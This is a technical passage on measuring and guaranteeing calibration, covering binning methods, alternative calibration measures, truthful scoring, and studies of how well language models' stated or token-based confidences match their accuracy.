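The third step averages the curve's outputs instead of the labels. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers and the curve's outputs in it are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9. The standard deviation is about 0.003 for the average of the outputs and about 0.036, twelve times as large, for the average of the labels, which are each 0 or 1.

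To reach an RMS calibration error of e with B bins, histogram binning needs on the order of B/e² labelled answers, while scaling-binning needs on the order of B + 1/e², ignoring logarithms. If B is 100 and e is 0.02, these expressions equal 250,000 and 2,600. They leave out constants, so they are not actual sample sizes, but they show how much more data histogram binning needs as bins are added. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, going from 5 to 20 bins made histogram binning's squared calibration error 3.7 times as large and left scaling-binning's almost unchanged.

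The saving depends on how well the curve fits. Kumar and colleagues guarantee that the squared calibration error is at most e² plus twice the smallest squared error that any curve in the chosen family achieves. If no curve in the family fits well, the guarantee is weak, however many answers there are. Gupta and Ramdas point out that the impossibility results mean that for some distributions every one-to-one curve does badly. Scaling-binning therefore lacks the distribution-free guarantee that histogram binning has.

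Scaling-binning produces forecasts that take only a few values, so an evaluator can measure their calibration error on fresh answers without assuming that the fitted curve is accurate. A bad curve then produces a large measured error. This is a strong argument for scaling-binning when labelled answers are scarce.

Kumar and colleagues compared scaling-binning with histogram binning on image classifiers, using 1,000 examples for recalibration. On ImageNet with 100 bins, histogram binning had nearly five times the calibration error of scaling-binning for the classifier's top choice. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning did better with few bins, and scaling-binning did better with more than about 30. They advise trying both. They used all 1,000 examples for each of the three steps because this worked better than splitting them, although their proof doesn't cover this reuse.

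### What binning costs

Binning discards differences between answers in the same bin. Suppose half of a bin's answers are correct 95 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent, so the reported confidence is 0.875. The user from the earlier example loses 1 unit per check and 8 per missed error. If the forecast separated the two halves, this user would trust the first and check the second, losing 0.7 per answer on average. With one number for both halves, the average loss is 1 whether the user checks everything or nothing.

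More bins preserve more of these differences but leave fewer labels in each. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) split the mean squared difference between the new forecast and the original system's calibration function into the new forecast's squared calibration error and the resolution that binning loses. Their bound on the first grows roughly as B/n, and their bound on the second shrinks as 1/B². The sum of the bounds is smallest when B is proportional to n^(1/3), so doubling the number of bins requires eight times as many answers. They assume that the calibration function never decreases and does not change too quickly.

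For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we apply histogram binning with 1,000 labelled answers.

| Bins | Resolution lost | Squared calibration error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |

The total is the average increase in the Brier score, and it is smallest with ten bins. But for 1,000 answers, Gupta and Ramdas's bound is 0.16 with ten bins and about 0.11 with five, so an evaluator who needs a tight guarantee will choose fewer bins than one who wants the best Brier score. The original system was already calibrated and has a better Brier score than all three versions, so its users would lose some accuracy by switching to a forecast that someone can verify.

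As with the noise-based method, the guarantee covers only the binned forecast, so it helps users only if they see the binned confidences. But the system in the table already gives only three values, so the intervals apply directly to its original forecasts.

### Wrong labels and related questions

All these guarantees assume correct labels. Suppose a grader accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. At the table's 0.9 level, where 85 percent of answers are correct, the grader would accept 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 77 percent. Histogram binning would then give a forecast of about 0.77 instead of 0.85, and using more answers labeled by the same grader would not remove this error.

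*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the false acceptance rate from each label and dividing by the difference between the true and false acceptance rates. Here (0.7725 − 0.05)/0.85 recovers 0.85. The correction requires that the grader's error rates not depend on the system's confidence. If the rates are unknown, they can be estimated from two or more graders whose mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. Such independence is doubtful for two language models, which may share misconceptions.

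An evaluator who doesn't correct for grading errors can add an allowance for them to the bound, as Manggala and colleagues do. If grading errors could shift the share of correct answers by 0.1, keeping the total error within 0.15 leaves 0.05 for sampling error. This requires about nine times as many answers per bin as the same total error would with perfect labels.

Labels for related questions may not be independent. If the 400 answers at 0.9 came from 40 questions, each asked in ten wordings that always received the same label, there would be only 40 independent labels, and the formula would give a half-width of 0.51 instead of 0.09. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) addresses this dependence in images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label. It extends histogram binning with a bound that accounts for how strongly each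 label influences the others. That influence has to be estimated, so the bound needs assumptions beyond those of the original method.

### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose a quarter of the table's questions are about tax law, including 100 of the 400 given a forecast of 0.9. At that level, the system gets 70 of the 100 tax questions right and 270 of the other 300, so its accuracy is 0.85. If half of users' questions are about tax law, 0.85 overstates the system's accuracy for them at that level.

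Gupta and colleagues weight each labelled answer by how much more common its kind of question is in use than in the sample. Tax questions get a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the others 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The weighted share correct is

(2 × 70 + 2/3 × 270) / (2 × 100 + 2/3 × 300) = 320/400 = 0.80.

The weighted method keeps a distribution-free guarantee if the evaluator knows the weights and the limits on their size, and if the chance of a correct answer to any given question stays the same. The bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, a factor of nine here. That is pessimistic for this example, where the weighted share is about as precise as an ordinary share from 300 answers. If the evaluator estimates the weights from unlabelled questions, Gupta and colleagues guarantee calibration only as the amount of data grows without limit and the estimated weights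 approach the true ones.

Sun, Song and Hero consider a different change, in which overall accuracy shifts but the distribution of confidences stays the same among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The old and new accuracies are then enough to adjust every confidence. If accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.60, the recalibrated values 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 would become about 0.75, 0.55 and 0.44. In a simulation with 1,000 old examples and 100 new ones, this adjustment had a total squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.019 for using the old recalibration unchanged and 0.051 for recalibrating from scratch on the new examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues made the same assumption to compare models of different accuracy. It fails for a system that becomes less confident when questions get harder.

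### When labels arrive one at a time

An evaluator may want to keep grading answers until the intervals are narrow enough. The ordinary intervals are not valid for this, because each check is another chance for one of them to miss the true share. Gupta and colleagues give wider intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

They describe the increase in width as small, since it is only a factor involving the logarithm of a logarithm. But the constants are large, and at the table's 0.9 level the half-width would be about 0.23 instead of 0.09. An evaluator who can plan ahead can get a narrower interval by fixing ten sample sizes at which to check the results and allowing each check a tenth of the failure probability. The original formula then gives a half-width of about 0.12 after 400 answers at that level.

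## Calibration measures that can be estimated for any distribution

Histogram binning gives an evaluator a guarantee, but it changes the confidences that users see. An evaluator who wants to keep the original confidences can replace ECE with a measure that can be estimated from a finite sample, whatever the distribution. Each such measure gives little or no weight to some miscalibration that ECE counts, so it matters whether users can safely ignore that miscalibration too.

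### A tiny change that raises ECE from 0 to 3/8

Suppose a system is right on 75 percent of questions and always gives a confidence of 0.75, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now lower the confidence to 0.749 for every correct answer and raise it to 0.751 for every wrong one. All the answers at 0.749 are correct and all those at 0.751 are wrong, so the ECE is

0.75 × 0.251 + 0.25 × 0.751 = 0.376.

In this example from Rossellini and colleagues, a shift of ε raises the ECE from 0 to 3/8 + ε, however small ε is.

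The binned ECE depends on the number of bins. It is 0.0005 with 10 or 15 equal-width bins but 0.376 with 20, which have a boundary at 0.75.

Gopalan and Hu consider this a serious defect. Low-precision arithmetic routinely drops the last digits of a prediction, and a developer who sees a high ECE can't tell whether the system is badly miscalibrated or very close to perfect calibration. But the jump in ECE is a fair warning for someone who acts only when confidence reaches 0.75, because that person would now act on exactly the wrong answers.

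### Distance from calibration

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how far a forecast f is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. This distance from calibration is the smallest value of E|f(X) − g(X)| over all perfectly calibrated forecasts g. In the example it is at most 0.001, because moving every confidence back to 0.75 restores calibration.

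The distance is never larger than the ECE. Replacing each confidence with the share of answers correct at that confidence gives a perfectly calibrated forecast, and the average change equals the ECE. In the invented table, the confidences become 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, an average change of 0.04.

A nearer calibrated forecast may exist. If the system always gets any given question right or always gets it wrong, a forecast can assign a confidence of about 0.64 to 22 of the 60 wrong answers at 0.9 and 40 of the 120 correct answers at 0.5. Of these 62 answers, 40 are correct. The answers left at 0.9 are about 90 percent correct, and those left at 0.5 are 50 percent correct. The average change in confidence over all answers is only about 0.011.

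If instead every answer at a given level has the same chance of being correct, no such selection is possible and the distance is 0.04. The confidences and labels look the same in both cases, so they do not determine the distance.

### Three measures from one formula

Other measures depend only on confidences and labels. Many of them have the form

largest value of E[w(f(X)) (Y − f(X))] over a class of weights w,

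where w gives each confidence a weight between −1 and 1. If the system is perfectly calibrated, Y − f(X) averages zero at every confidence level, so the result is zero for any class of weights. A larger class can detect more kinds of miscalibration but is harder to estimate.

Allowing every w gives the ECE, since the average is largest when w is 1 wherever the system is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, allows only weights with a slope of at most 1, so nearby confidences must have similar weights. Cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues propose, uses a weight of 1 inside one interval and 0 outside it, and takes the absolute value of the average.

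| Measure | Weights allowed | Invented table | Forecast of 0.749 and 0.751 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | any | 0.04 | 0.376 |
| Cutoff error | 1 inside an interval, 0 outside | 0.02 | 0.188 |
| Smooth error | slope at most 1 | 0.008 | 0.0009 |

In the invented table, the answers at 0.9 contribute −0.02 to the average of Y − f(X), those at 0.7 contribute 0, and those at 0.5 contribute +0.02. ECE adds the absolute values, which gives 0.04. The cutoff error is 0.02, because an interval containing only one of 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.02 in absolute value and an interval containing both gives 0. The smooth error is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, because the weights at 0.5 and 0.9 can differ by at most 0.4.

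In the all-or-nothing world, where the ECE is 1/3, the smooth and cutoff errors are both nearly zero because right and wrong answers average out over any interval that holds more than a tiny share of the confidences. Both errors are exactly zero in the calibrated world, so an estimator of these measures no longer has to distinguish the two worlds.

Rossellini and colleagues give the inequalities that link the measures:

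- (distance from calibration)² / 9 ≤ cutoff error ≤ ECE
- (distance from calibration)² / 8 ≤ smooth error ≤ 2 × distance from calibration

The smooth error is also at most twice the cutoff error, because a weight with a slope of at most 1 is a constant plus many small steps whose heights add up to at most 1.

The lower bound on cutoff error comes from dividing the confidence range into N equal bins and replacing each answer's confidence with the share of answers in its bin that are correct. The new forecast is perfectly calibrated, and the average change in confidence is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width, 1/N. Each bin is an interval, so the binned ECE is at most N times the cutoff error. With a cutoff error of 0.02 and seven bins, the distance is at most 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28, which is a weak guarantee.

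Błasiok and colleagues advise anyone who reports an ordinary binned ECE to add the bin width. By the same argument, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, apart from sampling error. With 15 equal-width bins, the bin width is about 0.067.

### What 1,000 answers can show

The cutoff error can be estimated by sorting the answers by confidence and keeping a running total of label minus confidence. The estimate is the largest difference between any two values of this total, divided by the number of answers. If several answers have the same confidence, the comparison uses only the total after the last of them.

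For any distribution, Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimate is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true cutoff error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 answers and δ = 0.1, this margin is 0.70. An estimate of 0.02 would then guarantee only that the true error is below 0.72, but a system with the table's confidences could not exceed 0.74 even if every answer were wrong. At this sample size, the bound says practically nothing. A margin of 0.05 takes about 196,000 answers.

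The constant of 20 comes from the method of proof. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed distribution can differ from the true one, gives a better constant. Applying it once to all the confidences and once to those of the correct answers gives a margin of 4√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). The margin is 0.17 for 1,000 answers, and reducing it to 0.05 requires about 12,000 answers.

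Like the binned ECE, the estimated cutoff error counts chance differences as error. If the table's confidences were all slightly different, a perfectly calibrated system would have an estimate of about 0.02 on average with 1,000 answers, the same as the table's true cutoff error. An evaluator can allow for this by comparing the estimate with estimates from artificial labels, as in T-Cal, but passing such a test doesn't put an upper limit on the error.

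The smooth error can also be estimated from a sample of size n using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Which distance from calibration a sample can estimate

Rossellini and colleagues, citing Błasiok and colleagues, also say that the distance from calibration can be estimated. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that estimating it can require a sample that grows with the number of possible questions, but this result concerns a different quantity from the one Rossellini and colleagues describe.

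Błasiok and colleagues distinguish three:

- The **true distance** allows the calibrated forecast to use anything about the question.
- The **upper distance** allows it to use only the original confidence, so all answers at one level must move together.
- The **lower distance** is the smallest true distance consistent with the observed pattern of confidences and labels.

For the table, the upper distance is 0.04 and the lower distance is at most about 0.011. The upper distance is always at most four times the square root of the lower distance. The lower distance is also always within a factor of two of the smooth error. Błasiok and colleagues analyse an estimator for the lower distance. They also show that the true distance cannot be estimated from confidences and labels alone, for the reason the table illustrates.

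Qiao considers an evaluator who also sees which question each answer belongs to. A quarter of the time the question has a confidence of 1/3, and a quarter of the time it has a confidence of 2/3. In both groups the answers are right half the time. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over k questions with a confidence of 1/2. There are two versions of these k questions:

- In the "pure" case, each of them has a 50 percent chance of a correct answer every time it comes up. Every question then has the same chance, so the only calibrated forecast is 1/2 for all of them. The distance is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.
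- In the "mixed" case, the system always gets about half of the k questions right and always gets the others wrong. Moving a quarter of the k questions, all always wrong, to 1/3 and another quarter, all always right, to 2/3 makes those levels calibrated. The distance is then at most about 1/24.

An evaluator can tell which case holds only when a question repeats, and repeats are rare until the sample size is on the order of √k. This argument assumes that questions arrive at random, so it does not apply if the evaluator can choose to repeat a question.

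Overestimating the distance is easier to avoid than underestimating it. With a sample on the order of 1/ε³ answers, the computed distance will not exceed the true one by more than ε, however many questions there are. A large computed distance is therefore evidence that the true distance is large, but a small one may be an underestimate.

Qiao also proves that computing the true distance exactly is NP-hard, even with complete knowledge of the distribution, so probably no efficient method exists. The difficulty arises in the table's example, where producing a calibrated forecast required moving the right number of wrong answers away from 0.9. When some questions are more common than others, this means finding a subset of given numbers with an exact total, a standard hard problem. None of these results affects the smooth error or the lower distance.

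### Whether a small error protects a decision

Suppose a user acts on an answer when its confidence is at least τ. The user loses τ by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − τ by passing over a correct one. If the confidences are true probabilities, the threshold τ minimizes the user's expected loss.

With τ = 0.75 and forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751, this user acts on every wrong answer and on no correct one. The average loss is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8. Ignoring the confidences and always acting would halve the loss, and acting only when the confidence is below 0.75 would reduce it to zero. Yet the distance from calibration and the smooth error are both at most 0.001, so a small value of either does not mean that this user can safely rely on the confidences.

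ECE and cutoff error both come with guarantees, which Rossellini and colleagues prove for every τ:

- The user's average loss exceeds that of the best possible rule based on the confidences by at most the ECE.
- It exceeds that of the best monotone rule, one that acts only above some threshold or only below one, by at most twice the cutoff error.

The proof uses the answers on which the user and the alternative rule disagree. Where the alternative rule acts and the user does not, the confidence is below τ, so the average of Y − τ is at most the average of Y − f(X). If the alternative rule is monotone, these answers occupy a single interval of confidence, and the cutoff error bounds the total of Y − f(X) over them. The same argument applies where the user acts and the alternative rule does not. If the alternative rule is a different threshold, there is only one interval of disagreement, and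 the factor of two is unnecessary.

For the earlier user with a threshold of 0.875, one unit of loss in the formula equals 8 of the user's units. Given the table's cutoff error, no other threshold would have reduced this user's loss by more than 0.02 × 8 × 1,000 = 160 units. Checking everything would have reduced it by 80.

A rule that is not monotone can disagree with the user on many intervals, and the small errors on each can add up. In the all-or-nothing world, a user with τ = 0.5 loses 1/8 on average, even though the cutoff error is nearly zero. Someone with a complete list of the confidences at which the system is right would lose nothing, but no finite sample could supply that list. Rossellini and colleagues also argue that such a benchmark is unrealistic, since nobody carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

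The argument is weaker for a language model that gives a confidence of 1.0 by default whenever it has failed to check its work, because a sensible user might trust 0.9 and distrust 1.0. The proof still extends to any rule that disagrees with the user's threshold on a few intervals, with the cutoff error multiplied by the number of intervals.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, ask when a sample can determine how much users lose by trusting the confidences. Their measure is the largest loss that users could avoid, under any bounded proper loss, by switching to a rule from a chosen family. It can be estimated for monotone rules and for rules that act on at most a fixed number of intervals. It cannot be estimated for the family of all rules, or even for the family of rules that adjust each confidence by a function with a slope of at most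 1. Such a function can cross a decision threshold any number of times with small wiggles, so it can produce almost any pattern of actions. Requiring the decision rules to be smooth therefore does not make the measure estimable, although requiring smooth weights does make a calibration measure estimable.

ECE can also overstate the harm. Gopalan and Hu consider confidences spread evenly over nearly the whole range, each too high by ε. The ECE is ε, but the worst-affected user with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses only about ε². If every confidence is 0.05 too high, that loss is about 0.0025. A system that always gives a confidence of 0.5 and is right 55 percent of the time also has an ECE of 0.05, but its user can lose 0.1.

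### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression recalibrates a system by fitting the non-decreasing function of confidence that is closest to the labels in squared error. The usual algorithm sorts the answers by confidence and starts with each answer in its own block. It merges two neighbouring blocks whenever the later one has a lower share of correct answers, and stops when the share never falls from one block to the next. Each answer's recalibrated confidence is the share correct in its block. The merging determines the number of blocks, so the user doesn't have to choose a number of bins.

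Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the cutoff error after isotonic regression is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n

with probability at least 1 − δ. On the labelled answers themselves the cutoff error is exactly zero, because every block's confidence equals its share correct. The bound only has to cover the difference between the sample and the population. It exceeds 1 for 1,000 answers, so it is uninformative there, but the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz argument again reduces it to 0.17.

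Platt scaling has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example where the confidences 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are equally common and the fitted curve stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The distance from calibration, the cutoff error and the ECE therefore all stay above zero in this example.

Swapping the results at 0.7 and 0.9 in the table shows why the two methods differ. The shares correct at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would then be 0.60, 0.85 and 0.70. Isotonic regression would merge the top two levels and give both 0.775, which is calibrated. Platt scaling keeps the three levels separate and either preserves or reverses their order, so it can't match shares that rise and then fall.

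Rossellini and colleagues propose a safeguard for those who prefer Platt scaling because it works well in small samples. It estimates the cutoff error after scaling and falls back on the base rate if the estimate exceeds a tolerance. They suggest a tolerance of about 0.71 for 1,000 answers, so the safeguard would hardly ever take effect at that size.

Gopalan and colleagues give another argument for isotonic regression. With enough data, the single adjustment it produces does nearly as well on every bounded proper loss as the best monotone adjustment for that loss. A developer can therefore choose the adjustment without knowing the users' losses.

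### Comparing neighbouring answers

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, stay closer to ECE. Their rankECE approximates the squared calibration error by multiplying pairs of differences, as Sun and colleagues' method does, but it pairs neighbours in the sorted list instead of answers in the same bin. When no two answers share a confidence, it works as follows:

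1. Sort the n answers by confidence.
2. Multiply each answer's label minus confidence by that of the next answer.
3. Add up the products and divide by n.

The population value of rankECE is the average of this result over all samples of size n, so it depends on n. Chatterjee and Barber prove that it is never negative and never larger than the true squared error. For n of at least 4, it is zero only if the system is perfectly calibrated. It is below the squared error by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap between the calibration function and the confidence.

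For any distribution, an estimate of rankECE from n samples is within √(81 ln(2/δ)/(32n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because V can be enormous. In the all-or-nothing world, the squared error is 1/6, but neighbouring labels are nearly unrelated, so rankECE is almost zero. It is positive, as the theorem requires, but too small to detect with any realistic sample.

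For 1,000 answers and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.087 on the squared scale. If the estimate were 0.003, like the table's squared error, the population value could be as high as 0.09, an RMS error of 0.30. The estimate is imprecise partly because the method uses only neighbouring pairs. For a perfectly calibrated system with confidences like the table's, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, compared with about 0.0005 for the debiased estimator, which uses every pair at the same level. The rank method is therefore a poor choice for a system with only a few distinct confidences. It is more useful when confidences are continuous and the evaluator does not want to choose bins.

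Błasiok and colleagues recommend a related measure that uses every pair of answers, with weights that decrease exponentially as the difference between the two confidences grows. It approximates the lower distance from calibration instead of the squared error. If the weights follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve instead, the measure can be far too small for a badly calibrated system.

### Measures that a forecaster cannot improve by misreporting

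Forecasters who know how an evaluator will score them may change their forecasts to get a better score. Suppose the true shares correct are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, as in the table, and an evaluator draws a fresh sample of 1,000 answers. A forecaster who states these shares has an average estimated ECE of about 0.019, through chance alone. A forecaster who gives every answer the base rate of 0.74 has an average of about 0.011, because the evaluator then estimates only one share instead of three.

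Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this problem is general. For the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing all the confidences with their average does not raise the measured error on any sample. This is true of cutoff error because the replacement leaves only the error over the whole range, which is one of the intervals already checked for the original forecast.

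They call a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities minimises its expected value. The Brier score is truthful, but it does not approach zero for a calibrated forecast. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) does both:

1. Draw a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and separate the answers with confidence below q from the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up confidence minus label over all answers, and square the total.
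3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all values of q.

In the table, a boundary between 0.5 and 0.9 leaves a total of −20 in one bin and +20 in the other, and any other boundary leaves a total of 0. The ATB is therefore 0.4 × (400 + 400) / 1,000² = 0.00032.

The main theorem splits the expected ATB into two parts. One is the ATB computed with the true probabilities in place of the labels, which is zero for an honest forecaster. The other is the sum of p(1 − p) over all answers, divided by n², where p is an answer's true probability of being correct. The variances of independent errors add, so the noise from each label doesn't depend on its bin, and a forecaster can't reduce the noise by merging confidences. Merging does help with the usual binned measures, because they divide by the size of each bin.

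When the evaluator draws the questions at random, only honest forecasting reaches the minimum expected ATB. In the example with 1,000 fresh answers, the expected ATB is 0.00018 for the true shares, 0.00019 for the base rate and 0.00051 for the table's original confidences. Forecasting the base rate for every question is therefore only slightly worse than forecasting the true shares.

Hartline and colleagues also prove that ATB is quadratically related to the smooth error and the lower distance. If step 2 uses absolute values instead of squares, and step 3 divides by n, the result is within a factor of three of the lower distance, but the measure is no longer truthful. Sorting the answers is the slowest part of the computation.

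Because ATB follows the smooth error, a low ATB also doesn't protect users who act at a threshold. The forecast that takes the values 0.749 and 0.751 has an ATB of about 0.00014 in a large sample, less than half the 0.00032 in the table, even though a user with a threshold of 0.75 would be wrong about every answer.

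## How well calibrated language models are about their own answers

Published calibration errors for language models range from less than 0.03 to almost 0.9. The measurements differ in the model, the questions, the estimator and the way of getting a confidence out of the model.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has lettered options, an evaluator can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer goes, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the confidence. Confidence is harder to measure when the answer is free text. The probability of "Washington" leaves out "George Washington", which is the same answer, and multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers, so a hundred tokens with a probability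 of 0.99 each have a combined probability of only 0.37.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number avoids both problems, and it works even when a company gives users only text. But the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and ordinary training does little to make it match the share of answers that are correct.

An evaluator can also ask the same question ten times and use the share of answers that agree as the forecast. This takes ten times as much computation and produces only multiples of 0.1, but having so few values makes calibration easier to measure. A developer with labelled answers can train a predictor of correctness, often a "probe", which is a simple formula that turns the model's internal activations into one number.

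### Asking a model whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to forecast whether a model's answers are correct. P(True) is a forecast about one answer, made after the model has given it. The model is shown the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is true or false, and the forecast is the token probability of "true". P(IK), for "I know", is a forecast of expected accuracy, made before the model answers. An extra output, trained on the model's past successes and failures, predicts the share of its sampled answers that will be correct.

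The largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated option probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as measured by ECE with ten equal-count bins. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. It also improved when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts at the question. P(IK) trained on trivia could help separate the mathematics and coding questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those subjects.

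Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Companies now also train their models to follow instructions, and many train them to reason at length before answering. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested such models on science and mathematics questions that need long answers. They applied four methods to the same stored responses: stated confidence, P(True), agreement among ten answers, and the product of the token probabilities over the whole response. Only agreement was well calibrated. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right, stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and the product of token probabilities fell towards zero.

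That is good evidence for agreement, with two reservations. First, Müller and colleagues summarise each method by the correlation between confidence and the share correct across bins, alongside calibration plots and ECE. A correlation can be high without good calibration, as in the invented table, where it is 0.99 even though two of the three levels are wrong. Second, in the multiple-choice part of the test, the models judged each option separately as right or wrong. With four options, three are wrong, so this differs from judging whether a chosen answer is correct.

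### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a trained predictor learns when it makes its prediction before the model answers. They tested ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The models answered without written reasoning.

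Before training, the models' stated numerical estimates of their own accuracy had an average correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy. Yax and colleagues then trained each model, together with a probe, to predict its accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on test topics that did not appear in training. The source of the confidence also changed between the two measurements, so the rise isn't due to training alone. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, because halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

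Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, which measures how concentrated its option probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were given the science and medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

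Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.97 on option B and 0.01 on each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if B is correct and 0.01 if C is correct, but its consistency is about 0.88 in both cases. A confidence computed from consistency alone must therefore be the same whether B is right or wrong. Asking again doesn't help, because the model will nearly always choose B. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's predictor gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option.

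Confidence based on a model's consistency can still be calibrated. If firm answers are right 85 percent of the time on some set of questions, a confidence of 0.85 for all of them matches their accuracy. That confidence is too high on a subject where firm answers are right only 60 percent of the time, and the model's consistency doesn't reveal the difference. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no better signal on unfamiliar material, because it can learn a false statement from its training text as firmly as a true one. Their evidence comes from small models recalling facts, and written reasoning might expose some of these errors.

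### Medical questions in Arabic and English

The probabilities that a small instruction-tuned model assigns to answer options can be very poorly calibrated. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model adapted for Arabic, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Mariya used the largest rescaled option probability as the confidence and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

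Qwen had a confidence above 0.99 in its answers to 68.9 percent of the English questions, and 65.6 percent of those answers were correct. In Arabic, the figures were 54.6 percent and 52.0 percent. The last column below measures discrimination by the gap between the model's top two options.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Temperature | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
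| Qwen, English | 0.561 | 0.948 | 0.386 | 8.7 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.430 | 0.916 | 0.486 | 10.9 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 0.369 | 0.611 | 0.242 | 3.4 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 5.7 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

In every row, the ECE before scaling is almost exactly the mean confidence minus the accuracy, so the error is nearly all general overconfidence, which a single temperature can correct. Mariya fitted the temperature on half of the questions, measured the ECE on the other half, and averaged over 20 random splits. Scaling removed between 82 and 93 percent of the error.

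Temperatures this high greatly reduce the confidences. If the other three options are equally likely, a temperature of 8.7 turns a confidence of 0.99 into about 0.39 and a confidence of 0.9999 into about 0.52. Both original confidences would look like near-certainty to a user, but the raw scores behind them are far apart, and scaling makes the difference visible. For Qwen in English, this difference helps predict which answers are correct. Answering only the fifth of the questions with the widest gap between the top two options reduced the error rate from 43.9 to 9.8 percent.

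Jais also has a low ECE after scaling, but its scaled confidences are less useful. In Arabic, 98 percent of them fall in two neighbouring bins close to the chance level, so Jais resembles the forecaster who gives every answer the base rate. The two sets of questions come from different exams and cover different subjects, so Mariya doesn't attribute the differences between the rows to language.

### Forecasts of future events

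A model may have seen the answers to exam questions in training. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided this problem with KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions about events in October and November 2025, after the training data of all five ended. Each model gave an answer and a number from 0 to 100, and Nel computed the ECE from these numbers with ten equal-width bins.

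The reported ECE was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.284 and 0.395 for the other four models. Nel concludes that all five are overconfident. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest error.

However, the prompt asked for the confidence that the outcome would be "yes", and most of the models seem not to have followed this instruction. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 confidence scores was below 50. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer. If so, a "no" with a confidence of 95 was counted as a 95 percent chance of "yes".

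| Model | Accuracy | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 0.094 |
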